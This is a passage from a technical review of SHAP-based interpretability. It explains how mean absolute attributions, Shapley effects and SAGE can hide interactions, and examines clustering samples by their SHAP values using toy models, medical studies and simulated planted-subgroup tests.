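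But these differences do not prove that the switch model has an interaction. Suppose that the features are independent and continuous. Then for each feature $j$, there is a function $g_j$ of that feature alone whose outputs have the same distribution as the feature's column of SHAP values. It maps each quantile of the feature to the same quantile of the column. Because the column averages zero, $g_j$ is also feature $j$'s SHAP value in the additive model $g_1 + \dots + g_d$. This model has no interactions, yet each of its SHAP columns has the same histogram as in the original model, and so the same variance, range and quantiles.

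To detect an interaction, the analyst needs something besides the columns, such as the model's output. For independent features, let $\sigma_u^2$ be the variance of the functional ANOVA term $f_u$. The output's variance is the sum of all the $\sigma_u^2$. Each SHAP value contains the fraction $1/|u|$ of a term, so its variance contains $\sigma_u^2/|u|^2$. Adding up over the $|u|$ features that share the term gives

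$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) = \sum_u \frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}.$$

This total equals the output's variance if the model has no interactions and is smaller otherwise. In the switch model, the total is 1.5 and the variance is 2. In the product model, the total is 0.5 and the variance is 1. The gap shows that interactions exist but not which features they involve, although correlated features can create a gap even in an additive model.

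As a different check, *InstaSHAP* recommends training an additive model on the same data and seeing whether it can match the original model's accuracy. If it can, SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. The switch model would fail this check because its best additive approximation, $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/2$, captures only half of the output's variance.

A chart of absolute values also omits the direction of each feature's effect. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use an additive model with one squared term and one linear term, each from a different feature. The squared feature can have the longer bar, but if it is symmetric around zero, its overall linear effect is zero. They propose fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs and reporting its coefficients beside the bars, along with how much of the output variance the linear model explains.

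Kim and colleagues first rescale the features and the output to a standard deviation of 1. For the switch model, their table would therefore show coefficients of about 0.35 for $x_1$ to $x_4$ and 0 for $s$, and the linear model would explain half of the variance. The analyst could tell from this fit that the linear model misses something, but not that it misses an interaction, because a curved effect of a single feature also lowers the fit.

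### Averaging within a known group

If the analyst already knows the groups, averaging within each one restores much of what the overall average hides. In the switch model, the mean absolute attributions are:

| Feature | All samples | $s$ negative | $s$ positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| $x_3$, $x_4$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| $s$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The bars for the features in use are now three times as long as the others. The unused features still have bars of 0.20 because SHAP still compares each sample with the whole population. Within each group, positive and negative values of each feature are equally common, so the signed means remain zero.

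The analyst has to split on the right feature. Dividing the samples by the sign of $x_1$ leaves all five bars at 0.40 in both halves. In the product model, even splitting on an interacting feature doesn't help, because both bars stay at 0.5 whether $x_1$ is positive or negative.

A feature's bar can differ in length between two groups even when the model applies the same rule to both. If the model computes $x_1 + x_2$ for everyone, the group whose members vary more in $x_1$ will have a longer bar for $x_1$.

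### What developers learned from several summaries

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied how practitioners use these charts. They first interviewed ten machine learning developers, including data scientists and doctoral students, about their use of interpretability tools. Although the interviews were not specifically about global rankings, all ten said they used rankings by mean absolute attribution. The rankings helped them check whether a model relied on sensible features, choose features for closer study and explain models to colleagues. Some already knew that the average could understate rare features with a large influence.

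Seven of the ten took part in a second study. Each saw a notebook with the usual ranking, then one that added three others:

- the range, from the lowest attribution to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of samples in which the feature had one of the three largest attributions.

The third statistic compares features within each sample, so unlike the other two it uses the rows of the attribution matrix.

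Four participants saw a model trained on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because of a few extreme values. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean (0.43) but were among the top three for 34%.

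The other three participants saw a model of the risk of death, trained on the NHANES health survey. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. This suggests that the white cell count mattered to a substantial group of patients, whereas outliers may explain the range of the red cell count.

An analyst can use these comparisons to find a possible subgroup, but not to confirm one. If few people have large capital gains, even a model that applies the same rule to everyone will give capital gains large attributions for only a few people.

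After seeing the extra rankings, participants became less certain that they understood the model. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" about each feature's importance. Five of the seven looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, either to learn about the model or to start debugging it. One participant found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped data. The main complaint was that comparing several rankings would take too long in everyday work.

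The study was small, each interview lasted about an hour, and everyone saw the notebooks in the same order. It did not measure whether the participants' new beliefs were more accurate. Their greater doubt was arguably still an improvement, because they had been overconfident with the first notebook even though it included plots of every feature's attributions.

### Shapley effects

Some methods define importance for the whole dataset from the start, instead of averaging explanations of single predictions. Shapley effects divide up the variance of the model's output. The value of a set of features is the variance that they explain:

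$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr).$$

Applying the Shapley formula to this value gives each feature a nonnegative score, and the scores add up to the output's variance. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the score for independent features as $\sum_{u \ni i} \sigma_u^2/|u|$. This formula splits the variance of each interaction equally among the features involved, much as a SHAP value splits the interaction itself.

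Each feature gets half of the variance in both the product model and the additive model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. In the switch model, $x_1$ to $x_4$ get 18.75% each and $s$ gets 25%. A linear model with a slightly larger weight on $s$ would produce the same unequal shares.

Correlation makes the scores even harder to interpret. Owen and Prieur consider two normal features with correlation $\rho$ and a model that uses only $x_1$. The unused feature, $x_2$, gets a share of $\rho^2/2$, which reaches one half when the correlation is perfect. An even split can therefore come from a pure interaction, from two separate effects or from one feature and its copy. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence.

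For independent features, a Shapley effect lies between two Sobol' indices that arise in its calculation. One is the share of variance the feature explains alone, and the other is the share explained by all terms that include it. In the product model, these are 0 and 1 for each feature, so together they reveal an interaction that can't be seen from the Shapley effect of ½.

These intermediate quantities take a lot of computation. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes an exact method that goes through every ordering of the features and a faster one that samples orderings at random. The faster method estimates Shapley effects well but does not give accurate Sobol' indices. For slow models, Iooss and Prieur recommend fitting a fast statistical approximation and analysing that instead.

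### SAGE

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) measures how much each feature improves the model's predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features as the reduction in average loss, or prediction error, compared with always predicting the mean:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathrm{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

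Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss, and $f_S$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. SAGE scores are the Shapley values of this function. They also equal the SHAP values computed for the loss instead of the output, averaged over the dataset with their signs kept. These averages don't cancel to zero, because the loss compares each prediction with the true outcome.

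This makes SAGE useful for finding faults. Covert and colleagues shifted the coding of the month by one in the test data for a bank marketing model. The month's SAGE score fell sharply, which identified it as the cause of the lost accuracy. Its mean absolute attribution might not have fallen, because a feature can have large effects on predictions while making them worse.

They also tested whether the scores of a set of features predicted how well a model retrained on that set would perform. SAGE was best or nearly best on all five datasets, with correlations from 0.49 on images of handwritten digits to 0.99 on the bank data. It needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging SHAP values of the loss.

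Covert and colleagues describe SAGE as accounting for interactions, in the sense that its scores include the benefit of interactions without showing them separately. The scores are the best additive approximation to $v(S)$ under a particular weighting of feature sets. Suppose the outcome follows the product model exactly and the loss is squared error. Each feature alone then has a value of 0, and both together have a value of 1. SAGE gives each feature ½, so its additive approximation wrongly credits each one with predictive power on its own. With squared error and a model that predicts as well as possible, SAGE scores equal Shapley effects.

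*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit features the model ignores if they are correlated with features it uses. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it may sometimes be desirable. Their practical algorithm replaces missing features without regard to correlation, so the scores better reflect what the model itself uses.

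### How reliably these methods find the right features

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested the methods on simulated data with known relevant features. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and recorded how often each method's top-ranked features were correct. They also measured how stable the selection was, with scores above 0.75 counting as excellent.

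For boosted decision trees, none of the methods reliably found all six relevant features when the smaller class had 100 samples per feature. With 200 per feature, Shapley effects and SAGE found all six most of the time, while mean absolute SHAP values rarely did. The stability scores were 0.83 for Shapley effects, 0.81 for SAGE and 0.69 for mean absolute SHAP values. Classification was almost perfect with the features selected by any of the three methods, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

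This is evidence from only four simulated datasets for preferring the two dataset-wide methods for choosing features. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the properties that define Shapley values do not lead to a good choice of features, so the evidence is not a guarantee. The test also checked only whether a method identified the features that mattered. A method could pass it perfectly without showing whether those features act separately, interact or matter for different groups of samples.

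## Clustering samples by their attributions

Clustering groups samples with similar rows in the attribution matrix, rather than averaging each column. It can separate subgroups that look alike in the raw features, but the usual algorithms work only if the subgroups differ in their average attributions. Some of the resulting clusters reflect only differences in predicted score.

### The procedure

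The details vary between studies, but the steps are usually these:

1. Train a model to predict an outcome from the features.
2. Compute the SHAP values of every sample.
3. If there are many features, compress each row to a few numbers.
4. Cluster the rows.
5. Average the attributions and the raw features within each cluster to see what distinguishes it.

The clusters depend on which outcome the model predicts. A model of infection and a model of death can give the same patient very different attributions, so clustering can group that patient with different people.

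A model may also have memorized noise in its training data, which would show up in the SHAP values. To avoid this, *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) divides the data into parts and explains each part with a model trained on the others. It repeats this with new divisions and averages the results. If the outcome has several classes, each feature has one SHAP value per class, and all of these are placed side by side in the sample's row.

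Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the rows by keeping the directions in which they vary most. It is linear, so clusters that are far apart in the compressed data are also far apart in the original rows. UMAP and the similar t-SNE mainly preserve each sample's nearest neighbours, and the distances between clusters on their plots are unreliable. In a later comparison of models on Alzheimer's data, Lin and Fukuyama found that UMAP misplaced clusters relative to one another. When they averaged the SHAP values within each cluster and projected the averages with PCA, the clusters fell into three sets that matched the three diagnoses.

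Using UMAP only for plots does little harm. But some studies, including *Explainable Mortality Prediction for Liver Transplant Candidates with Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, cluster the UMAP coordinates, so any false gap that UMAP creates can become a boundary between clusters. Zheng and colleagues clustered the SHAP values directly and used t-SNE for their plots.

Three clustering algorithms are common. In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm alternates between assigning each sample to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its samples. It returns $k$ clusters even if the data contain no distinct groups. Hierarchical clustering starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, and the analyst decides where to stop. HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. It doesn't need the number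 of clusters in advance, and it can leave some samples unassigned.

The data rarely determine the number of clusters. In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026) clustered 3,016 hospital patients whose falls a model had detected. They chose nine clusters, which they describe as a clinically useful resolution rather than the uniquely best one. The silhouette score was 0.155. This score compares each sample's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap.

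### From census incomes to COVID-19 symptoms

Lundberg and colleagues introduced supervised clustering using a census dataset. They trained a model of 500 boosted trees to predict the log-odds that a person earned at least $50,000 a year, computed SHAP values for 2,000 people and applied hierarchical clustering to those values. Their plot showed each person's attributions as a stack of coloured bars, with people who had similar attributions side by side. They labelled a few of the noticeable groups with the features that defined them.

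They also compared SHAP values with Saabas values, an older kind of attribution for decision trees. The Saabas method follows a sample from the top of the tree to its leaf and credits the change in expected output at each split to the feature used there. It therefore considers only one of the feature orderings that SHAP averages over.

To score a clustering, Lundberg and colleagues replaced each sample's model output with the average output of its group and calculated $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that these averages explained. $R^2$ is 1 when every sample has its own group and falls to 0 when all samples share one. As the groups merged, clustering by SHAP values gave a higher $R^2$ than clustering by Saabas values on the census data and, by a wider margin, on a dataset that linked gene activity to cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease.

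This is evidence that SHAP values represent the model's output better than Saabas values do, but not that the members of a group share reasons for their predictions, because $R^2$ is high for any grouping with similar outputs inside each group. Grouping people by predicted score alone would give a very high $R^2$. If the scores are evenly spread, cutting them into ten equal bands gives an $R^2$ of 0.99.

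The clusters also had no demonstrated use at first, as *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space* pointed out before applying the idea to cancer subtypes. Cooper, Doyle and Bourke applied clustering by attributions to COVID-19 in *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery* (2021), using the self-reported symptoms of 2,479 people who had tested positive. According to Zheng and colleagues, the method trains a model with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, then computes SHAP values, compresses them with UMAP and clusters the result with HDBSCAN. The analysis found 16 symptom presentations that simple decision rules could tell apart. Later medical studies have copied these steps, including *Exploring metabolic anomalies in COVID-19 and post-COVID-19*, which applied them to metabolites.

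A model's attributions can form 16 well-separated clusters even if the model treats every group the same way. Suppose an additive model relies on four yes-or-no symptoms. Each combination of symptoms has its own row of attributions, so there are $2^4 = 16$ distinct rows. Simple rules can separate them perfectly because each cluster corresponds to one combination of symptoms. The clusters may still be useful to a doctor, since they leave out symptoms that don't help predict the outcome.

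### Why attributions can work better than raw features

With SHAP values, the model decides how much each feature counts towards the distance between samples. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the squared distance between the rows of two samples $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\sum_j (\phi_j - \phi_j')^2 = \sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j - x_j')^2.$$

Many analysts standardize columns before clustering, which would undo this weighting. For a linear model, dividing each SHAP column by its standard deviation gives the standardized raw features, apart from changes of sign. A feature that the model barely uses would then count as much in the clustering as the most important one.

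In the Alzheimer's data, for example, one feature lost its influence. In the raw data, Lin and Fukuyama saw two groups of cognitively normal people, who differed in how many copies they had of a gene variant associated with the disease. Both groups fell into the same cluster of SHAP values, because the gene contributed about equally to their predictions.

Attributions can also separate samples that get the same output for different reasons. Lin and Fukuyama found two clusters of Alzheimer's patients with almost identical average predictions. In one, a dementia rating based on interviews contributed 1.91 on average towards the diagnosis and a short cognitive test contributed 0.22. In the other, the rating contributed 0.57 and the test 1.21. A histogram of predicted scores would not separate these clusters. But an additive model could have produced them, so they don't show that the model applied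 a different rule to each group.

Clustering samples by their attributions assumes that the same reason appears in the same column for every sample, which isn't true for images. Lin and Fukuyama trained a neural network that recognized handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, but the SHAP values for several different digits formed one large cluster. The same pen stroke falls on different pixels in different images, so two images that the network classified for the same reason can have very different rows of SHAP values.

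### The product model: opposite subgroups with identical rows

Clustering SHAP values cannot recover the two subgroups of the product model, in which $x_1$ has opposite effects. The samples $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ belong to opposite subgroups but have the same SHAP values, so every algorithm must put them in the same cluster. The same is true of the other two samples. The two resulting clusters are perfectly tight, but each is split evenly between the subgroups, and they differ only in whether the output was 1 or −1. With absolute values, every row is $(½, ½)$, so the samples no longer separate by output either.

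Lin and Fukuyama nevertheless separated the two routes in their simulated data, although the formula contained a product. Their score for one class, relative to a reference class, was

$$4x_1x_2 + 4x_1 + 4x_2 + \text{(linear terms in eight other features)},$$

with each feature spread evenly between −5 and 5. The SHAP value of $x_1$ in this formula is $4x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, and that of $x_2$ is $4x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. The table gives their averages for each combination of signs, first for the full formula and then for the product term alone.

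| Signs of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Full formula | Only $4x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 22.5, 22.5 | 12.5, 12.5 |
| −, − | 2.5, 2.5 | 12.5, 12.5 |
| +, − | −2.5, −22.5 | −12.5, −12.5 |
| −, + | −22.5, −2.5 | −12.5, −12.5 |

The full formula has four distinct centres, and Lin and Fukuyama found four main clusters. The two clusters with opposite signs were the two routes to the reference class. Without the main effects $4x_1$ and $4x_2$, those two routes would have the same centre. The experiment therefore shows that clustering can find subgroups in a model with an interaction, but in this case the main effects separated them.

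A finer clustering of the same data split one of the four groups in two. The new groups differed mainly in a feature that enters the formula only as a linear term, so the split did not correspond to a different rule.

### The switch model: different rules with the same centre

Attributions in the switch model differ between the two groups because a feature's attribution is three quarters of its value when the model uses it and a quarter when it doesn't. But the signed attributions average zero within each group, so both groups are centred at the origin.

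This matters because k-means looks for clusters whose centres are far apart. Let $p_g$ be the share of samples in group $g$ and $\mu_g$ the group's average row. If the columns average zero over the dataset, the total spread of the rows divides into two parts:

$$\mathrm{E}\lVert\phi\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{E}\bigl[\lVert\phi - \mu_g\rVert^2 \mid g\bigr]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\lVert\mu_g\rVert^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

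The total is fixed, so minimizing the first part maximizes the second. The switch model's true groups score zero on the second part, the worst possible score and no better than a random split of the samples.

K-means will still return two clusters if k is set to 2. In a large sample, it splits the rows by their position along the direction in which they spread most, which is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1.56)$ for $x_1$ to $x_4$ and $s$. This position has a correlation of 0.99 with the model's output, so the two clusters match the division into above-average and below-average outputs for about 96% of samples. Their agreement with the true groups is no better than chance. There is also no gap between the groups for HDBSCAN to find, because both are densest around the origin, where they overlap.

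Taking absolute values before clustering fixes the problem in this model. The centres are then the mean absolute attributions within each group, which are three times as large for the two features in use as for the other two. Assigning each sample to the nearer centre amounts to picking the pair of features with the larger total absolute attribution, which gives the right group for about 90% of samples. Errors occur when the absolute values of the unused features add up to more than three times those of the used ones.

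Taking absolute values has a drawback in other models, because it merges samples whose outputs a feature moved in opposite directions. Under $f = x_1 + x_2$, the samples $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ get the same output for opposite reasons, but taking absolute values makes their attribution rows identical.

The signed rows of the switch model contain enough information to separate the groups. The SHAP value of $s$ always equals $(\phi_3 + \phi_4)/3 - \phi_1 - \phi_2$ when $s$ is positive and $(\phi_1 + \phi_2)/3 - \phi_3 - \phi_4$ when $s$ is negative. A method that searched for such equations could separate almost every sample, at least if the model had learned the switch exactly, but the usual clustering algorithms compare distances instead.

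In general, centre-based clustering can recover subgroups only if their average attributions differ by enough to stand out from the variation within each group. It is not enough for the model to apply different rules to them. Suppose $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the switch model have a mean of 1 instead of 0. The rules are unchanged, but samples with positive $s$ now have a higher average output, and SHAP attributes the difference to $s$. The average SHAP value of $s$ becomes 1 in one group and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of ½ in each, and k-means puts about 98% of samples in the right group.

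A yes-or-no feature with a large effect can meet the condition without any difference in rules. Zheng and colleagues clustered patients with delirium after surgery by their SHAP values, and almost everyone in one cluster had dementia. They took this as support for their approach because dementia is a known risk factor for delirium, but an analyst could have found much the same group by sorting the patients by the dementia column.

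### Clusters that restate the predicted score

Because the attributions in a row add up to the prediction minus a constant, two samples with very different predictions must have different rows. For $d$ features,

$$\sum_j (\phi_j - \phi_j')^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\bigl(f(x) - f(x')\bigr)^2}{d}.$$

Clusters of similar rows consequently tend to have similar scores, and in some datasets the score is most of what they capture.

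Some researchers expect or even want clusters to follow the model's predictions. Zargari Marandi (2024), in *ExplaineR*, a software package for clustering SHAP values, expects three clusters of patients to be those at high risk, those at low risk and those whose predictions are uncertain. *A Machine Learning Model for Risk Stratification of Postdiagnosis Diabetic Ketoacidosis Hospitalization* presents its clusters as a way to stratify patients by risk, but the sum of each patient's SHAP values already does that without clustering.

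Clustering samples by their attributions becomes a problem when an analyst interprets the clusters as different kinds of disease. Wong, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases Using UK Biobank*, clustered the SHAP values of 2,386 people with severe COVID-19 and found two groups. One group had higher SHAP values for most risk factors, including age, which mostly means that the model predicted a higher risk for that group.

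Wong and colleagues' clustering of 477 fatal cases looked more promising. One of three clusters had low attributions for age and high ones for waist circumference, and another had high attributions for age and for signs of diabetes. They suggest that these groups may differ in how the disease develops. However, the mean absolute attribution of age in the wider cohort was 0.708, about 20 times that of waist circumference (0.035), so the clusters probably differ mainly in age, and therefore in predicted risk.

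Comparisons with raw features have the same problem. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues applied their nine cluster centres to 9,139 new patients whom the model had flagged as likely to fall. The share who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across the SHAP clusters, a gap of 32.5 percentage points, compared with gaps of 7 to 11 points for clusters of raw features. But SHAP values, unlike raw features, contain the predicted risk, so the SHAP clusters should separate fallers better even if they capture nothing else. Nine bands of predicted risk would have been a more demanding comparison. The 45.0% also came from a cluster of only 140 patients, and the next highest share was 24.8%.

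A simple check is to divide the predicted scores into as many bands as there are clusters and compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. A value near 1 means that the clusters add little information beyond the scores.

Another test is to cluster only samples with similar scores. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Unplanned Readmission Due to Major Adverse Cardiac Events* clustered only patients whose predicted risk was above the 75th percentile. Scores can still vary a lot within that top quarter, so a narrower band would be a stronger test.

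The analyst can also remove the score from the rows by subtracting each row's average from its entries. Every row then adds up to zero, and only differences between features remain. In the product model, every row becomes $(0, 0)$, so both clusters disappear. If the clusters in real data remain after this step, the features must contribute in different proportions.

Two of the nine clusters in the study of falls had similar risks but different attributions. In one, 13.8% of the flagged patients fell and the average predicted risk was 14.6%. In the other, 13.6% fell and the average predicted risk was 15.2%. A nurse could not have told the two groups apart from the risk scores alone, but the predictions in the first cluster relied more on rehabilitation and physical therapy, and those in the second on complex treatments, radiotherapy and chemotherapy.

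## Tests on simulated data with planted subgroups

Simulated data let an experimenter count how many cases a clustering puts in the right group, which isn't possible with hospital records because nobody knows the true groups. The experimenter plants groups in the data, trains a model without the group labels, and checks whether clustering the model's attributions recovers the groups. Most of these tests succeeded, some almost perfectly. But the planted groups nearly always differed in their average attributions, which makes them easier to find, and no test compared the result with clustering the raw data using only the features that mattered.

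### Hidden classes

Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Clusters in Explanation Space*, hid the known classes in their datasets from the model by merging them into two. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to tell the two merged classes apart. They then hierarchically clustered the model's SHAP values and scored the clusters against the original classes with adjusted mutual information. For comparison, they clustered the raw features and scored those clusters the same way.

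The four datasets were:

- synthetic data with 50 features and 16 classes, each a single clump at one corner of a four-dimensional hypercube
- Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes
- 164 measurements from brain scans of 10,000 people in the UK Biobank, with four equal age groups as the classes
- the activity of 60,498 genes in 8,500 people from the Cancer Genome Atlas, with six immune subtypes of cancer tissue as the classes.

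For the brain scans, one merged class contained the youngest and oldest quarters of the participants. For the other datasets, it contained the first three classes. The table gives adjusted mutual information, where 0 means no better than chance. For the last two columns, the researchers compressed the data to two dimensions with t-SNE before clustering.

| Dataset | Raw features | SHAP values | Raw features, t-SNE | SHAP values, t-SNE |
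|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Brain scans | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cancer genes | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

SHAP values scored higher than raw features on every dataset, by an average of 0.45 without t-SNE. A later version of the paper, *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space*, reports the same scores.

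Schulz and colleagues also concluded that compressing the data helps SHAP values more than raw features, because t-SNE raised the score by an average of 0.13 for SHAP values and 0.06 for raw features. This difference comes entirely from the synthetic data. On the other three datasets, t-SNE helped raw features more, raising the score by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.04 for SHAP values.

The result on the brain scans, 0.15, is only a little better than chance, although the 2019 abstract lists it among the most compelling. The choice of classes may explain this. Suppose the random forest relies on the volume of grey matter, which tends to shrink with age. A very large volume suggests a young person and a very small one suggests an old person, but both are evidence for the same merged class. The SHAP value is then high at both ends, just as the model $|x_1| + x_2$ gives $x_1$ the same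 SHAP value at −0.8 and 0.8. The SHAP value therefore would not separate the young from the old, although the raw volume would.

The score of 0.00 for raw Fashion-MNIST images is suspiciously low. The dataset's first three classes are T-shirts, trousers and pullovers. Trousers have a very different outline from the other two, so clustering the pixels should separate at least that class. The gain from using SHAP values may be smaller than it looks.

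The 16 groups in the synthetic data form clusters in the raw features, but they differ along only four dimensions. The random forest helps by giving little weight to features that don't distinguish the merged classes. Success still depends on which corners share a label. If one merged class consisted of two opposite corners, flipping the sign of every coordinate would swap the two corners without changing any label. If a model had learned this rule exactly, the two corners would have identical SHAP values, like the matching samples in the product model.

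### Groups defined by rules

Zheng and colleagues planted groups that don't form clusters in the raw data. They simulated 3,000 patients with 30 independent standard normal features. One group was healthy, and three groups had the same disease for different reasons.

| Group | Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| α | healthy | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all below 0 |
| β | ill | $x_{12} > 0.5$, and $x_{10} > 0.5$ or $x_{11} > 0.5$ |
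| γ | ill | $x_{13} > 0.5$, $x_{10} \le 0.5$ and $x_{14} \le 0.5$ |
| δ | ill | $x_{16} > 0.5$, $x_{10} \le 0.5$ and $x_{15} \le 0.5$ |

The other 20 features were noise. The researchers trained a classifier to predict only whether a patient was ill, then applied hierarchical clustering to its SHAP values. They measured purity, the share of a cluster's members that belong to the group it represents, and it was at or near 100% for every group. For the raw features, they show a plot in which the groups are mixed together but give no purity score.

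With independent normal features, about 53% of patients satisfy none of the four rules. Among those who satisfy a disease rule, about 13% satisfy more than one, and one in eight also satisfies the healthy rule. The published algorithm lists the rules but gives no procedure for patients who satisfy none or several. Near-perfect purity would be hard to reach if patients with two kinds of disease stayed in the data, because no single label fits them.

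How the researchers handled these patients also affects what the model has to learn. If they dropped everyone who satisfied no rule and everyone who satisfied both the healthy rule and a disease rule, a patient would be healthy exactly when $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ were all negative. The model could then predict the outcome perfectly from those three features without using the ones that distinguish the three kinds of disease, and clustering its SHAP values would reveal nothing about those kinds. This probably didn't happen, because the most important features by SHAP value overlapped with the true ones for each group.

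If patients who satisfy no disease rule count as healthy, each kind of disease has a feature with a strong main effect. Patients with $x_{13}$ above 0.5 have a 63% chance of being ill, compared with 29% for everyone else. The figures are the same for $x_{16}$, and 70% and 26% for $x_{12}$. Every patient in group γ has a high $x_{13}$, so the average SHAP value of $x_{13}$ is higher there than in the other groups. Clustering by distance works well in this situation.

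Purity is also lenient because it doesn't penalize splitting a group into pieces. If an algorithm cut three equal groups into ten pure clusters each, purity would be 100%, but the adjusted Rand index would be only 0.13.

The two-route simulation by Lin and Fukuyama, which appears in two of their papers, had 1,500 samples and three classes, with scores

$$f_1 = 4x_1x_2 + 4x_1 + 4x_2 + L_1, \qquad f_2 = 4x_1x_2 - 4x_1 - 4x_2 + L_2, \qquad f_3 = 0.$$

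$L_1$ and $L_2$ are sums of the other eight features with random weights. The probability of each class is proportional to $e$ raised to that class's score. Class 1 mostly contains samples in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, and Class 2 mostly contains samples in which both are negative. Class 3 mostly contains samples in which the signs differ, either with $x_1$ positive and $x_2$ negative or the reverse. The researchers drew each label at random from these probabilities, so even a perfect model would make some mistakes.

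In the 2025 paper, XGBoost correctly classified 90% of test samples. In the 2026 paper, Lin and Fukuyama reported accuracies of 89% for a single decision tree, 94% for XGBoost and 96% for a neural network. With each model, the SHAP values formed four main clusters, including one for each route. The papers give no score for how well the clusters match the routes, so it is unclear how many samples ended up in the wrong cluster.

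Recovery depended on the main effects. For example, the points $(2, -2)$ and $(-2, 2)$ lie on different routes, and their SHAP values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $f_1$ are $(0, -16)$ and $(-16, 0)$. If $f_1$ had only the product term, both points would have SHAP values of $(-8, -8)$.

### Tests with LIME

In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) planted two groups in data with two features, A and B. In the first group, both features lay between 0 and 2, and only A predicted the class. In the second, both lay between 3 and 5, and only B predicted the class. The researchers trained a small neural network, which reached 99% accuracy, and computed LIME coefficients for 2,000 test samples.

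Their clustering method, GAM (global attribution mapping), takes the absolute value of each coefficient and rescales each row to sum to 1. It measures the distance between two rows by how differently they rank the features, giving more weight to important features. It then clusters the rows with k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses one of the samples as the centre of each cluster.

With equal groups, GAM found clusters of 953 and 1,047 samples. A accounted for 93% of the attribution in the sample at the centre of one cluster, and B accounted for 95% in the sample at the centre of the other. When the first group made up 75% of the samples, its cluster contained 72% of all samples. These sizes are close to the planted ones, but they don't show how many samples were in the right cluster, because samples wrongly placed in one cluster offset those wrongly placed in the other.

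The same procedure did worse with two other attribution methods in the paper's appendix. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradient along a path from a baseline input to the sample. With these attributions, GAM found clusters of 610 and 1,390 samples, so at least 390 samples were in the wrong cluster if the two groups were equal in size. DeepLIFT also compares each sample with a baseline, and its attributions and the resulting clusters varied greatly with the choice of baseline. SHAP depends similarly on its background data, so it could have had the same problem.

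In *SUBPLEX*, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with 10,000 samples and a random forest that was 99.95% accurate. To see how well k-means handles noisy attributions, they added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers between 0 and 0.5 to the two columns of LIME coefficients. The clusters' agreement with the planted groups fell drastically, but compressing the rows with PCA before clustering largely prevented this.

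With so many columns, noise can hide the real differences between rows. Across 1,000 noise columns, noise alone makes the squared distance between two rows about 42, and this typically varies by 1.6 from pair to pair. A difference of 0.5 in both real columns adds only 0.5. PCA helps because the groups differ along a single direction, and the rows vary more in that direction than in any one noise column.

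This is a harsh test because the noise columns contained values as large as a real attribution might be, whereas the exact SHAP value of a feature that the model ignores is zero. Chan and colleagues also used the plain Rand index, on which a random split into two halves scores about 0.5, so moderate scores look better than they are.

Zhang, Song and colleagues report a clearer failure of LIME in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). They used a decision tree that split on the first three of eight features to divide samples into six groups. In each group, the class depended on a different set of three features. They trained a random forest, picked one sample from each group, ran LIME on it 100 times and recorded the three features with the largest coefficients.

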